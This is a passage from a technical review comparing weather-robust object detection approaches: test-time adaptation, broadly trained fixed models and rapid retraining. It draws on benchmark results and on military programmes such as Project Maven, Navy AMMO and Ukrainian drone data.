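| ActMAD | 64.65 | 61.03 | 54.11 | 46.66 |
| WHW | 65.51 | 68.43 | 68.32 | 54.96 |
| CD-Buffer | 69.93 | 70.72 | 68.02 | 63.51 |
| CD-Buffer, light version | 67.92 | 69.14 | 70.24 | 68.49 |

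ActMAD began 14 points above the unadapted detector and ended almost 4 points below it. Song and colleagues attribute this decline to updating all the weights, which lets errors build up and erases what the model learned from clear images. But keeping most weights fixed did not fully prevent the decline. WHW lost more than 13 points between the fifth and tenth rounds, and the full CD-Buffer lost 7 points from its peak. Only BufferTTA, the slowest to improve, kept rising throughout.

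In the densest fog, ActMAD still scored well above the unadapted detector after ten rounds (34.2 against 21.3). The loss appeared in lighter fog, where the original weights had worked fairly well. On a foggy night, ActMAD might therefore improve a patrol's detector until the fog began to lift, then make it worse than the unadapted one. In a separate test with 750 metres of visibility, ActMAD lowered the score from 74.7 to 68.1, which suggests that adapting can be harmful when the detector already works well.

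### Teacher and student in the field

Self-training can also run during use without large batches or stored statistics. *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to RF-DETR, a fast transformer-based detector. The deployed model acts as the teacher. It detects objects in two lightly altered versions of each incoming image, merges the boxes, discards those that score below 0.3 and removes duplicates. The student trains on the remaining boxes in the usual way, and the teacher's weights then move 0.1% of the way toward the student's.

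The threshold is much lower than the usual 0.8, so more false labels get through. To compensate, the loss gives more weight to confident, well-placed boxes. When Abedi and colleagues removed both the filtering and this weighting, the gain from adaptation almost disappeared.

On Foggy Cityscapes, FogTTA raised RF-DETR's AP50 from 56.1 to 57.6, and every class improved. An oracle trained on labelled foggy images reached 60.8, so FogTTA closed about a third of the gap. The gain is small, but RF-DETR is a much better detector than the one used for CD-Buffer's results. Even without adaptation, it scored more than 10 points above the best of the other adapted detectors in the same comparison. Abedi and colleagues measured FogTTA after it had adapted to the whole foggy training set, one image at a time, and they used other foggy images for the test. In that respect, the test resembles adaptation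 before fielding. A vehicle entering its first fog bank would not yet have this benefit.

Cao and colleagues address changing weather with AMROD, which also handles one image at a time. It tracks the average confidence of the teacher's boxes. If a new image's average is far above or below the recent level, the conditions have probably changed and the pseudo-labels may be unreliable, so AMROD pauses training until the scores settle. It sets a separate confidence threshold for each class. After each update, it also resets some weights to their original values, giving priority to those that currently affect the loss least.

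AMROD was run through ten rounds of ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow, with the same 400 images of each condition every time. AP50 averaged 40.4 over the ten rounds, against 36.0 without adaptation. At night it rose from 18.7 to 20.1 in the first round and 25.4 in the tenth. Most of the night gain came after the detector had trained repeatedly on the same 400 images, which a detector on a moving vehicle would not do. The pauses reduced the number of updates by about a sixth but added only 0.1 points. CoTTA, an earlier teacher-student method, again showed that long use can reduce accuracy. In fog, its score fell from 53.7 in the first round to 50.9 in the tenth, below the 52.3 without adaptation.

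For comparison, Lavoie and colleagues ran self-training before fielding and reached 29.5 on ACDC's night images. Their detector and test images differed, but the result gives no reason to prefer online training when target images are available in advance. Online training also takes its pseudo-labels from whatever the camera records, including scenes an opponent has arranged.

### Adapting vision-language detectors

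A vision-language detector, such as Grounding DINO or YOLO-World, recognises classes from their names. It turns the word "truck" and each region of the image into vectors, then scores each region by how closely its vector matches the word's. Users can therefore add a class by typing its name. Fog alters the region's vector but not the word's, which weakens the match. This design also lets developers adapt the detector without changing the network's main weights.

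Gao and colleagues train prompts, which are small sets of extra numbers that the detector processes together with the words and the image. The teacher and student models differ only in these prompts. On Pascal-C, the average AP50 for Grounding DINO rose from 44.8 to 56.2. Text prompts alone added 0.6 points. Image prompts had a much larger effect but needed good starting values. Poor ones lowered the score to 41.4, while starting from average features of the first test image raised it to 53.4. Gains in simulated weather were below the 11.4-point average, at 7.5 points in snow and 1.8 in fog. Pixelated images, where the score rose from 10.3 to 42.8, account for about a fifth of the average gain.

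*VLOD-TTA* (Belal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) returns to entropy minimisation but gives more weight to boxes that overlap many others. Before removing duplicates, a detector proposes many overlapping boxes around a real object and usually fewer around a false alarm. In one of the paper's examples, 167 boxes supported a person and 45 supported a dog that was not there, although the best dog box scored slightly higher. Tent's objective would make the detector more confident in both. VLOD-TTA weights each box by the size of its cluster of overlapping boxes, raised to the power 1.1, so each person box counts about four times as much as each dog box. It trains small added modules for one step and also chooses the most suitable of several text descriptions for each class.

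On ExDark's real low-light photographs, VLOD-TTA raised AP50 from 64.7 to 67.4 for YOLO-World and from 66.2 to 68.9 for Grounding DINO. It resets the modules after every image, which prevents the build-up of errors seen in ActMAD but also stops the detector from accumulating knowledge of the current weather. Belal and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting works less well for many tiny objects with little overlap, which is how distant vehicles often appear.

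Some methods adapt without backpropagation, the step that traces a loss back through the network. In *Reward-Guided Semantic Evolution for Test-time Adaptive Object Detection* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the detector makes 1,000 slightly different copies of the word vector for each class it has found with high confidence. It compares every copy with the regions it has labelled as that class, in the current image and in a small memory of earlier ones. From then on, it uses a weighted average of the copies that matched better than the original.

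Suppose, in two dimensions, that the vector for "car" is 40 degrees from the vectors of foggy cars, a cosine similarity of 0.77. A copy turned 10 degrees toward the foggy cars has a similarity of 0.87, and one turned 10 degrees away has 0.64. The method keeps the first copy and discards the second. It still relies on the detector's own labels, so if the detector labels many foggy trucks as cars, the vector for "car" moves toward trucks.

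Zhou and colleagues report that the method raised Grounding DINO's AP50 on Foggy Cityscapes from 23.88 to 29.96, and that it took about a quarter more time per image in a separate speed test. With a larger image network, the score rose from 31.34 to 39.63. Grounding DINO had not trained on Cityscapes labels, which helps to explain why its scores are far below RF-DETR's. The smaller version still barely detected some classes, with scores rising only from 3.4 to 5.7 for riders and from 0.1 to 0.9 for trains. The method updates a word only after the detector has found a confident example, so it can do little for a class that the detector misses from the start.

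## The case for fixed weights, broader training and frequent releases

A detector that adapts in the field can come to behave differently from the version that was tested. Advocates of fixed weights prevent this by training the model on a wider range of conditions and changing it only through tested releases.

Clear-weather training alone is not enough, even for fairly recent detectors. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without adaptation. The largest loss was 62.9% of the clear-weather AP50, at night. DETR, a transformer-based detector and the weakest of the five, kept 69% of its score on average across all conditions. Scores fell most for buses and least for cars, although the fog images contained only 23 buses. Different streets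 and cameras probably account for some of the losses, since BDD100K is American and ACDC is Swiss, though Mahin and colleagues attribute them to weather alone.

### Varying the training images

Strong augmentation alters the training images at random, so that the detector cannot rely on details that bad weather removes. AugMix, a common method, applies several short chains of random operations to an image x, such as changing its contrast or reducing its number of colours. It then mixes the results with the original:

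x_new = m · x + (1 − m) · Σ wᵢ · chainᵢ(x)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.4 and three chains with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 change it to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, their weighted average is 0.24. If m is 0.5, the pixel becomes 0.32. Mixing produces widely varied images but seldom makes an object unrecognizable. OA-DG, a newer method, alters objects and background separately.

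*GIFT* (2026) compares these methods on Cityscapes-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to Cityscapes images at five strengths. All the detectors below use Faster R-CNN's detection stage and were trained on uncorrupted images. The scores are AP50.

| Detector | Undamaged | Fog | Snow | Sensor-like noise | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42.2 | 29.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 15.4 |
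| AugMix | 39.5 | 31.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 18.1 |
| OA-DG | 43.4 | 38.4 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 21.8 |
| Frozen DINOv2 backbone | 44.0 | 39.5 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 29.3 |

Fog lowers the plain detector's score by 12 points but OA-DG's by only 5. Neither augmentation method helps much in snow, perhaps because changes in colour and contrast resemble thin fog more than white flakes blocking the view.

Training on labelled images of real bad weather is a more direct remedy. Adding bad-weather images to the clear ones need not make the detector much worse on clear days, as da Silva and Camargo Junior found with generated fog. A single fixed model can therefore cover both clear and foggy weather, at least when the fog resembles the fog in its training images.

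### Large pretrained backbones

The last row of the table shows what a large pretrained network adds. The DINOv2 backbone's weights stayed fixed, and only the detection stage was trained, on clear Cityscapes images. The backbone's pretraining images very probably included many taken at night or in bad weather, so it may already have seen snow even though the detection stage had not.

Ordinary fine-tuning can damage what such a backbone has learned. *GIFT* therefore restricts the changes, using a mathematical operation called a Householder reflection:

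H = I − 2vvᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length 1. Training adjusts v. The operation reflects other vectors in the plane perpendicular to v. If v is (1, 0), then (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4) and (4, 3) becomes (−4, 3). Both vectors still have length 5, and the angle between them is unchanged. Six reflections in a row rotate the backbone's weight vectors without changing the angles between them. The method then blends the rotated weights with the originals and rescales individual channels, so it preserves these angles only approximately.

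After training only on sunny days, this detector scored 58.3 AP50 in fog, 65.9 in rain at dusk and 49.9 on rainy nights. These results come from the Diverse Weather Dataset, a set of street scenes with seven object classes. Its creators rendered the rain by computer, so real rain may be harder. Smaller networks score far lower on the dataset's rainy-night images. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) reports 28.1 on them for its own method with Faster R-CNN, up from 24.5 for an earlier method.

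*VFM4SDG* (2026) also uses a pretrained vision model to stabilize a detector trained on daytime images, and accuracy improved most, by about 11%, on rainy nights. The main cause of lost accuracy was missed objects rather than misclassified ones. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a fairly small detector on a frozen backbone matched the best systems on ordinary photographs and clearly beat them on COCO-O, a test set of unfamiliar images ranging from bad weather to cartoons.

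### Open-vocabulary detectors straight from the shelf

Users can also try vision-language (or open-vocabulary) detectors, such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, without any driving labels. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025), a review, tested several on the Diverse Weather Dataset and lists them beside detectors trained on the dataset's labelled clear-day images. Among the latter, S-DGOD separates features that depend on the weather from those that do not, and Diversification relies mainly on varied training images.

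| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DGOD, clear-day labels | 56.1 | 33.5 | 36.6 | 28.2 | 16.6 |
| Diversification, clear-day labels | 52.8 | 37.2 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 24.1 |
| Grounding DINO, no labels | 38.9 | 30.2 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| YOLO-World, no labels | 36.3 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 25.8 | 13.6 |

Grounding DINO keeps 78% of its clear-day score in fog, against 60% for S-DGOD, so its broad training seems to make it steadier. But its clear-day score is much lower, and it keeps only 35% of that score on rainy nights. Diversification keeps 46% on rainy nights and scores higher than Grounding DINO in every condition. A larger version of Grounding DINO scored below the smaller one in all five conditions, which suggests that the test's settings or wording also lowered these models' scores.

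The review also lists much higher scores for YOLO-World, apparently after fine-tuning, including 54.2 for both clear and rainy nights. The rainy-night score is probably a copying error, since every other model in the table does far worse in the rain.

On Foggy Cityscapes, *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) measured 34.3 for Grounding DINO with no training on the dataset. FogTTA measured 56.1 for RF-DETR, which was trained on labelled clear-weather Cityscapes images and not adapted to fog. Broad pretraining helps, but it does not replace labelled examples when the list of classes is known.

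Open-vocabulary detectors also have difficulties unrelated to weather. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested them on overhead images with 80 classes. The best, OWLv2, found about a quarter of the objects, and YOLO-World found 1.5%. The study attributes these results more to confusion over the class names than to a failure to locate the objects. A military user would therefore do better to train a detection stage on labelled military vehicles than to rely on a text prompt such as "missile launcher".

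### Thermal cameras and radar

Some advocates of fixed weights would spend the money on other sensors, which can record objects that an ordinary camera misses. A thermal camera records the heat objects give off, so a running engine stands out in complete darkness. Thermal cameras are less reliable in thick fog, because the droplets are about as large as the wavelengths they use. Automotive radar uses wavelengths of around 4 millimetres, hundreds of times larger than the droplets, so it passes through fog easily. But it produces a coarse picture and emits a signal that an opponent can detect.

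*DinoRADE* (2026) combines radar with camera features from DINOv3. It reached an average precision of 51% for pedestrians in fog under a stricter measure that also requires the right position in three dimensions. The camera features helped most in good weather, as one would expect if radar contributes more to detection in fog.

According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026), the US Navy is buying a system for five destroyers. Its software will detect and track vessels using both ordinary and infrared cameras, and the system will also send selected clips ashore for retraining.

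New sensors bring a new domain shift, for example when a detector trained on colour photographs is given thermal images. In *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (Euromaidan Press, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says that tracking by thermal camera at night needs its own training and evaluation.

### Project Maven's first updates

The best-known example of rapid retraining dates from December 2017, when Project Maven's software first analysed live video from small drones over the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and around 80% just over a week into the trial. The developers had trained it on thousands of hours of archived drone video, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings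 and unfamiliar animals. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. Analysts helped by correcting its mistakes.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018) differs slightly, reporting about six updates in five days at a site in Africa. The software had a "Train AI" button for this purpose. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, who worked on the project, argued for fielding a model with 80% of the desired capability and retraining it from the first day.

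A 20-point rise in a week is more than most adaptation methods in this field achieve. However, neither account concerns weather, and neither explains what counted as correct, how many objects the team checked or whether the later test used different footage. The updates also tuned the model to one area, and Kraus's report that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong suggests that the 80% did not hold everywhere.

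### Retraining underwater drones in days

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) gives better evidence on speed. Its models help underwater drones find mines, mainly with sonar. At an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy cut the time needed to update a model from six months to a few days, a 97% reduction, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, reports that the Navy has since awarded Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the system. The software also monitors how models perform in the field and helps the Navy identify failures.

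Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. That is the company's estimate. AMMO shows that a navy can shorten the update cycle, but the reports give no detection rates before and after an update, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy each release gains.

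### Half a million hours of drone footage

Frequent releases need a steady supply of labelled images, which the war in Ukraine now provides. DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (June 2026) reported that Enabled Intelligence, an American labelling company, was offering labelled drone footage from the war to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. The labels cover vehicles, aerial objects and activity on the ground, and some of the footage is thermal video. The company also holds a labelling contract worth up to $708 million that supports Maven.

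Peter Kant, its chief executive, said the footage includes every weather condition, but he is selling the data and did not say how many hours show night, fog or snow. Half a million hours could still contain little snow, because crews often keep drones on the ground in bad weather.

Ukraine's defence ministry runs a similar platform, Avengers AI Labs, with about 5 million images and video frames from cameras and infrared sensors. Britain will be its first foreign partner, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). The ministry says models trained on this data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time, but gives no breakdown by weather or time of day.

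### Drones in fog over Ukraine

Other accounts of battlefield systems also give few numbers. Axe (2025), in *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them*, writes that fog can blind an ordinary attack drone until it is within about 50 feet of its target. He adds that drones with AI-assisted targeting can pick out vehicles in poor visibility, citing a recent demonstration by a Ukrainian unit. Many systems do less. The Kyiv Independent describes software that holds a target after jamming cuts the pilot's link, but the pilot must first select the target on the video, and in fog may never see one.

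Bad weather still gave attackers a large advantage in late 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* cites a senior Ukrainian officer's estimate that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into Pokrovsk at a time in rain or fog, compared with no more than 10 in fair weather. Some of this difference arose because drones could not fly, which no detector can fix. StrategyPage's *The Fog Of War In Ukraine* recommends thermal and night-vision sensors for fog, but notes that they cost more.

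### Labels, sudden weather and jammed links

Critics object that labelling is too slow and expensive to keep up with a war. A developer who works for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that preparing and labelling data, along with training, always takes the most time and money. But a force can share one labelled collection among many models, and experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that even a few labels help a lot. Adapted detectors need some labels too, for testing.

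Weather can also change during a flight, before a new release arrives. A broadly trained model needs neither a new release nor time to adjust if its training included both kinds of weather. For something new, retraining may be faster than critics assume. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes an exercise in which operators labelled a new underwater sound, retrained a sonar model and sent the update to helicopters over an encrypted link. Lockheed Martin says each retraining took under five minutes. This works only when a person notices the new sound and can name it, so it wouldn't help with a truck that fog hides from both the detector and the operator.

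The encrypted link is also a weakness, because an opponent may jam it. A fixed model keeps working without a link, and ground crews can install the next release between flights. But jamming can also stop the newest footage from reaching the developers, so that release may not cover the conditions that caused the trouble. Test-time adaptation has an advantage here because it doesn't require sending footage to developers or receiving a new release. Frequent releases also leave little time for checks. At Maven's pace in 2017, testers would have had little more than a day for each version.

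## How much of the measured gain comes from adaptation

Papers on adaptation usually report how much a detector improved over a source-only model. This difference measures the effect of adaptation only if the two models are otherwise alike. Kay and colleagues rebuilt five published methods to check this and found that much of the reported gain came from better training that needs no foggy images. Advocates of fixed weights can cite this result, because a broadly trained detector gets that part of the gain without adapting.

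### A fair baseline

In earlier papers, adaptation looked extremely effective. On Foggy Cityscapes, the usual source-only model scored 23.5 AP50, and the usual oracle, which was trained on fog labels, scored 42.7. Adaptive Teacher, which combines self-training with feature alignment, scored 50.9 without any fog labels, apparently beating the oracle by about eight points.

Kay and colleagues traced much of this to the reference models. Self-training keeps the teacher as the finished detector, which benefits from averaged weights and from the strong alterations to the student's images. Both techniques tend to make a detector more accurate on unfamiliar images, and neither requires images of the target conditions, but the reference models were usually trained without these techniques. Kay and colleagues argue that the baseline should include any technique that works without target images. Adding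 both techniques raised their source-only model's score on Foggy Cityscapes by 7.2 points to 59.1, although its training included no foggy images, and raised the oracle's score by 2.6 points.

The original papers also used different code, networks and image sizes, and sometimes different test labels. Adaptive Teacher's published score was 3.3 points higher than that of a method called MIC, but MIC scored higher when both were evaluated on the same labels.

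Kay and colleagues therefore ran every method in one program with the same settings. SADA aligns features at several scales, and Probabilistic Teacher self-trains with soft labels. UMT combines self-training with images translated by CycleGAN. MIC combines self-training with alignment and hides patches of the student's images. ALDI++ is Kay and colleagues' own method. The columns below give AP50 on Foggy Cityscapes for three starting points: a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs without bounding boxes; the same network pretrained on COCO, which has boxes; and ViTDet, a stronger transformer-based network.

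| Model | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, COCO | ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 51.9 | 59.1 | 68.1 |
| SADA | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.4 |
| Probabilistic Teacher | 51.5 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| UMT | 56.7 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| MIC | 54.0 | 61.7 | 70.6 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 61.0 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| ALDI++ | 63.9 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
| Oracle | 62.4 | 67.2 | 74.5 |

When training starts from COCO-pretrained weights, SADA scores 54.2, which is 2.3 points higher than the source-only model before its improvements but 4.9 points lower than the improved one. Some of that 4.9-point gap may arise because SADA does not average its weights, since a source-only model without averaging also scored lower. The gap therefore does not prove that SADA's alignment did harm.

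Measured from the improved baseline of 59.1, feature alignment gains 2.6 points (to 61.7), self-training gains 4.6 (to 63.7) and the two together gain 4.8 (to 63.9). Measured from a baseline 7.2 points lower, self-training would seem to gain 11.8 points, but about 60% of that gain would be unrelated to training on foggy images.

Weight averaging accounts for part of the apparent gain, but self-training also needs it to work well, because averaging improves the pseudo-labels. Self-training scored 52.9 with a teacher that never changed, 53.8 with the latest student as its own teacher, and 63.5 with an averaged teacher.

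### Share of the gap closed

The share of the gap closed compares a gain with the distance to the oracle:

share closed = (adapted − source-only) / (oracle − source-only)

Adaptive Teacher's published scores imply that it closed 143% of the gap, calculated as (50.9 − 23.5) / (42.7 − 23.5). In Kay and colleagues' tests, it closed 87% of the gap when training started from ImageNet weights and 52% when it started from COCO weights. With ViTDet, adaptation lowered the score, so the share was negative.

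Starting from COCO weights, ALDI++ came within 0.4 points of the oracle, closing 95% of the gap. It first trains on strongly altered clear images while averaging the model's weights, then self-trains with soft labels on equal numbers of clear and foggy images. It uses no feature alignment. The first stage added 4.7 points compared with starting self-training directly from COCO weights.

With the ImageNet start, ALDI++ closed 114% of the gap. The figure can exceed 100% because the oracle was trained only on foggy images, while ALDI++ also used labelled clear ones. The choice of oracle matters even more when target images are scarce. Lavoie and colleagues trained a detector on only the 400 labelled fog images in ACDC, and it scored 48.6, compared with 61.2 for a detector trained on clear images from Cityscapes. Training on both sets gave 70.3, which is a more sensible upper reference.

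### Stronger networks and other shifts

As the starting model improved, ALDI++'s gain on Foggy Cityscapes shrank from 12.0 points to 7.7 and then to 2.9. With ViTDet, ALDI++ closed only 45% of the gap, and MIC was the only other method to beat the source-only model. ViTDet without adaptation scored 68.1, higher than any adapted ResNet-50 detector. A developer with an old network would probably gain more by replacing it than by adapting it.

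The pattern is less regular on BDD100K's daytime images, where the shift is a change of city and camera. Lavoie and colleagues found that ordinary self-training added only 1.0 point to VGG16, an old network, but 4.8 to ResNet-50 and 3.2 to a small transformer, possibly because the weakest network's pseudo-labels were too poor to learn from. Their own system, DINO Teacher, takes its labels from a much larger fixed model. Its gains shrank with stronger networks but stayed large, at 18.7 points for VGG16, 14.6 for ResNet-50 and 10.0 for the transformer.

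Kay and colleagues also tested two shifts unrelated to weather. When detectors trained to find cars in video-game images were adapted to real ones, all five rebuilt methods scored below the source-only model's 76.8, while ALDI++ gained 1.4 points. Adaptation worked much better on sonar video of salmon, where detectors trained on footage from one river site were adapted to another with about 29,000 unlabelled frames. With the COCO start, ALDI++ raised AP50 from 66.7 to 76.1 and MIC raised it to 75.5, while UMT and SADA lowered it. The sonar test used real footage and more than 13,000 test frames, so it is good evidence that adaptation can help outside a simulation. The results also show that a method's rank on Foggy Cityscapes does not reliably predict how well it will do on other tasks.

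### Later papers and the baseline problem

*Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (2025) independently re-measured the released ALDI++ model at 67.6 in simulated fog, slightly above the published 66.8. The paper lists 53.8 for an ordinary detector of the same size. Readers who compared 67.6 with 53.8 would attribute about 14 points to adaptation, nearly twice the 7.7 that ALDI++ gained over the improved baseline.

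*ALDI-RAY* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) applied ALDI++ to X-ray images of luggage collected in three different periods. Average precision rose from 40.2 with the source-only model to 56.4 with ALDI++. But the source-only model was a plain Faster R-CNN, so the 16-point difference also includes the effects of better training. ALDI++ led the best earlier adaptation method by only 1.6 points. Switching the adapted detector to ViTDet raised its average by another 16 points, as much as the apparent gain from adaptation.

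Zhang and colleagues compared methods that use a few human labels from the target domain with a fair baseline, plain training on the same labels. In simulated fog, their ten more elaborate methods beat plain training by an average of only 0.1 points when 1% of images had labels. With 5% or 10% labelled, they did worse than plain training by an average of 0.8 to 0.9 points. A paper that compared such a method only with label-free adaptation would have reported a gain of several points and credited it to the method rather than to the labels.

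None of these experiments used military images, but the same check would work on them. An armed force comparing detectors could require each supplier to submit its adapted model along with an unadapted one that has the same network, augmentation and weight averaging. It could then test both on the same images.

### Choosing the final model without labels

Developers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every few thousand training steps. In most published experiments, they score the checkpoints on labelled target images and report the best one. They choose settings such as the strength of feature alignment in the same way. A user of label-free adaptation would not have these labels. Kay and colleagues also used them, and say that all published results, including their own, should therefore count as upper bounds.

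Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, measured how much a detector's score depends on which training checkpoint is used. They trained detectors with four adaptation methods and compared the last checkpoint from each method with the best. In simulated fog, the last scored 0.9 to 1.8 points lower, enough to change the ranking of similar methods. The gap was much larger when Adaptive Teacher was used to adapt a detector from video-game images to real streets, where the best checkpoint scored 47.4 and the last 28.4.

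Yu and colleagues propose choosing a checkpoint with their Detection Adaptation Score, which needs no target labels. It combines two measurements:

1. The first tests stability. The program changes the model's weights slightly at random and matches the new boxes with the old ones. For each pair, it subtracts the boxes' overlap from the change in class probabilities, measured as a divergence. If the overlap is 0.95 and the divergence 0.02, the mismatch is −0.93. With an overlap of 0.60 and a divergence of 0.30, it is −0.30. Lower is better, because models that tolerate small changes to their weights often work better on new images.
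2. The second compares features. The program averages the features of each predicted class, separately for clear and foggy images. A checkpoint scores well if foggy cars lie close to clear cars and far from trucks.

The program rescales each measurement to run from 0 to 1 across the saved checkpoints, then adds them.

Across four methods and three kinds of shift, the last checkpoints averaged 39.3 AP50, those chosen by the new score 42.5 and the best ones 43.4. On real streets, the score recovered all 19 points that Adaptive Teacher had lost by its last checkpoint, but for another method it chose a checkpoint almost seven points below the best. In simulated fog, the only weather condition tested, the averages were 42.7 for the last checkpoints, 43.3 for the chosen ones and 43.8 for the best. An older measure designed for image classifiers also reached 43.3 in fog, so the new score had no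 clear advantage over it there.

Yu and colleagues also used the score to compare separate training runs with different loss weights in simulated fog, and it tracked the runs' true accuracy closely. But the score only ranks models, so an armed force would still need labelled images to estimate how many vehicles the best one will miss.

### Simulated fog and real weather

Lavoie and colleagues call the simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes a relatively easy shift. They also tested the same type of method on ACDC, which has real bad weather and a different city and camera. They trained the upper reference model on labelled images from both Cityscapes and ACDC.

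| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 61.2 | 19.7 | 37.0 | 46.3 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 62.2 | 29.5 | 37.7 | 55.2 |
| DINO Teacher | 68.6 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 56.8 |
| Trained on both sets of labels | 70.3 | 37.2 | 44.0 | 57.5 |
| Share closed by Adaptive Teacher | 11% | 56% | 10% | 79% |
| Share closed by DINO Teacher | 81% | 95% | 29% | 94% |

In Lavoie and colleagues' tests in real fog, Adaptive Teacher closed only 11% of the gap, compared with 87% in Kay and colleagues' tests in simulated fog. Both used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The realism of the fog is only one possible reason for the difference. Lavoie and colleagues had 400 unlabelled fog images for adaptation, while the simulated set, Foggy Cityscapes, has 8,925, and the two teams used different image sizes. The percentages are also imprecise because the test sets are small.

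Adaptation can still help in real weather. DINO Teacher closed most of the gap in three of the four conditions, and the comparison is reasonably fair because the baseline also used averaged weights. Its labels came from a model too large for most vehicles, although the finished detector is small. Large relative gains can still leave a detector performing poorly. At night, DINO Teacher closed 95% of the gap but scored only 36.4. CD-Buffer is an even clearer example, because it nearly doubled a night score that was very low to begin with.

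Zhang and colleagues also found smaller gains on real images, although these were daytime images from BDD100K. Four self-training methods closed 47% to 70% of the gap in simulated fog, but the best closed only 31% on the real images.

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, tested whether training on simulated fog helps in real fog. They added fog to 270,000 labelled images from Waymo, an American driving dataset, and trained Faster R-CNN on either the clear or the foggy versions. The fog-trained detectors did better in simulated fog but slightly worse on 1,140 photographs of real fog, where mean average precision was 6.5 after training on clear images, 6.3 after training on one fog density and 5.9 after training on several. A second fog simulator gave no benefit either. All these scores are very low, probably because the cameras and streets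 also differed, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of fog alone. It does show that gains in simulated fog may not carry over to real fog.

Using some real labels changed the result considerably. A detector trained on a small set of real fog images reached 25.5. Training it first on simulated Waymo fog lowered this to 24.5 or 24.9 with the usual settings. With a learning rate ten times higher, which adjusts the weights more at each step, training first on simulated fog raised the score by up to 1.2 points.

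More realistic-looking simulated fog may not improve detection accuracy. Volunteers judged Mohamed and Huang's fog more realistic than an older simulator's in 93% of 440 comparisons, but in a controlled test the two kinds of fog produced no significant difference in detection accuracy.

### Objects the annotators could not see

Test labels for images taken in real bad weather can miss objects. If fog hides a car from the annotators, they draw no box around it, and if a detector then finds the car, the test counts the detection as a false alarm.

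Suppose a foggy scene contains five cars but the annotators labelled only four. Detector A finds three of the labelled cars, and detector B finds the same three plus the unlabelled one. A's F1 score is 0.86 and B's is 0.75, because B's detection of the unlabelled car counts as a false positive. With complete labels, B would rank higher, scoring 0.89 to A's 0.75.

Khairy and Elias argue that missing labels hid part of the gain from CADENet, their system for enhancing images before detection. In one hazy image, enhancement raised recall on the labelled objects from 0.5 to 1.0, but the detector also found an unlabelled vehicle, which counted as a false alarm. Over the whole test, recall rose by one percentage point while F1 hardly changed. They conclude that the reported F1 gain is a lower limit on the true gain, and recommend recall as the main measure.

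That conclusion goes too far. The detector can also find unlabelled objects in the original images, so missing labels may lower both scores. The reported gain is a lower limit only if enhancement reveals more unlabelled objects than it conceals. Some of the 199 extra false alarms may also be real mistakes, and Khairy and Elias acknowledge that only new manual labels could show which. Recall avoids the problem of unlabelled objects, but a detector could score well on it by filling the image with boxes.

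The problem also affects methods other than enhancement. *DinoRADE*, which combines radar with a camera, produced some "false alarms" that were real objects missing from the labels. Weather had completely blocked the camera in an estimated 4,900 of the dataset's 35,000 frames. Radar can detect objects in such frames, so scoring against camera-based labels could penalise the sensor that works best in them.

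Simulated fog creates the opposite error because its labels include cars that the added fog has made invisible. Every detector, including the oracle, loses points for missing them. Scores in real and simulated fog are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same detector.

Additional images can make labels more complete. *ACDC* (2021), which introduced the dataset, describes how annotators label pixels by class. They first mark what they can identify in the bad-weather image, then add more using the surrounding video and a picture of the same place in normal conditions. The second picture helps with roads and buildings, but cars and people will usually have moved, so the video is more useful for labelling them. On a test range, an armed force could avoid much of the difficulty of labelling vehicles in fog by recording where it parked each one before the fog came in.

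## Whether the gains hold for drone and aerial images

Most of the gains described so far were measured on images from cameras on cars. Drone images show vehicles from above, usually smaller and through more air, and researchers have tested adaptation on such images far less often. The published tests mostly show gains, but the largest was measured on simulated haze and against a weak baseline.

### What changes from above

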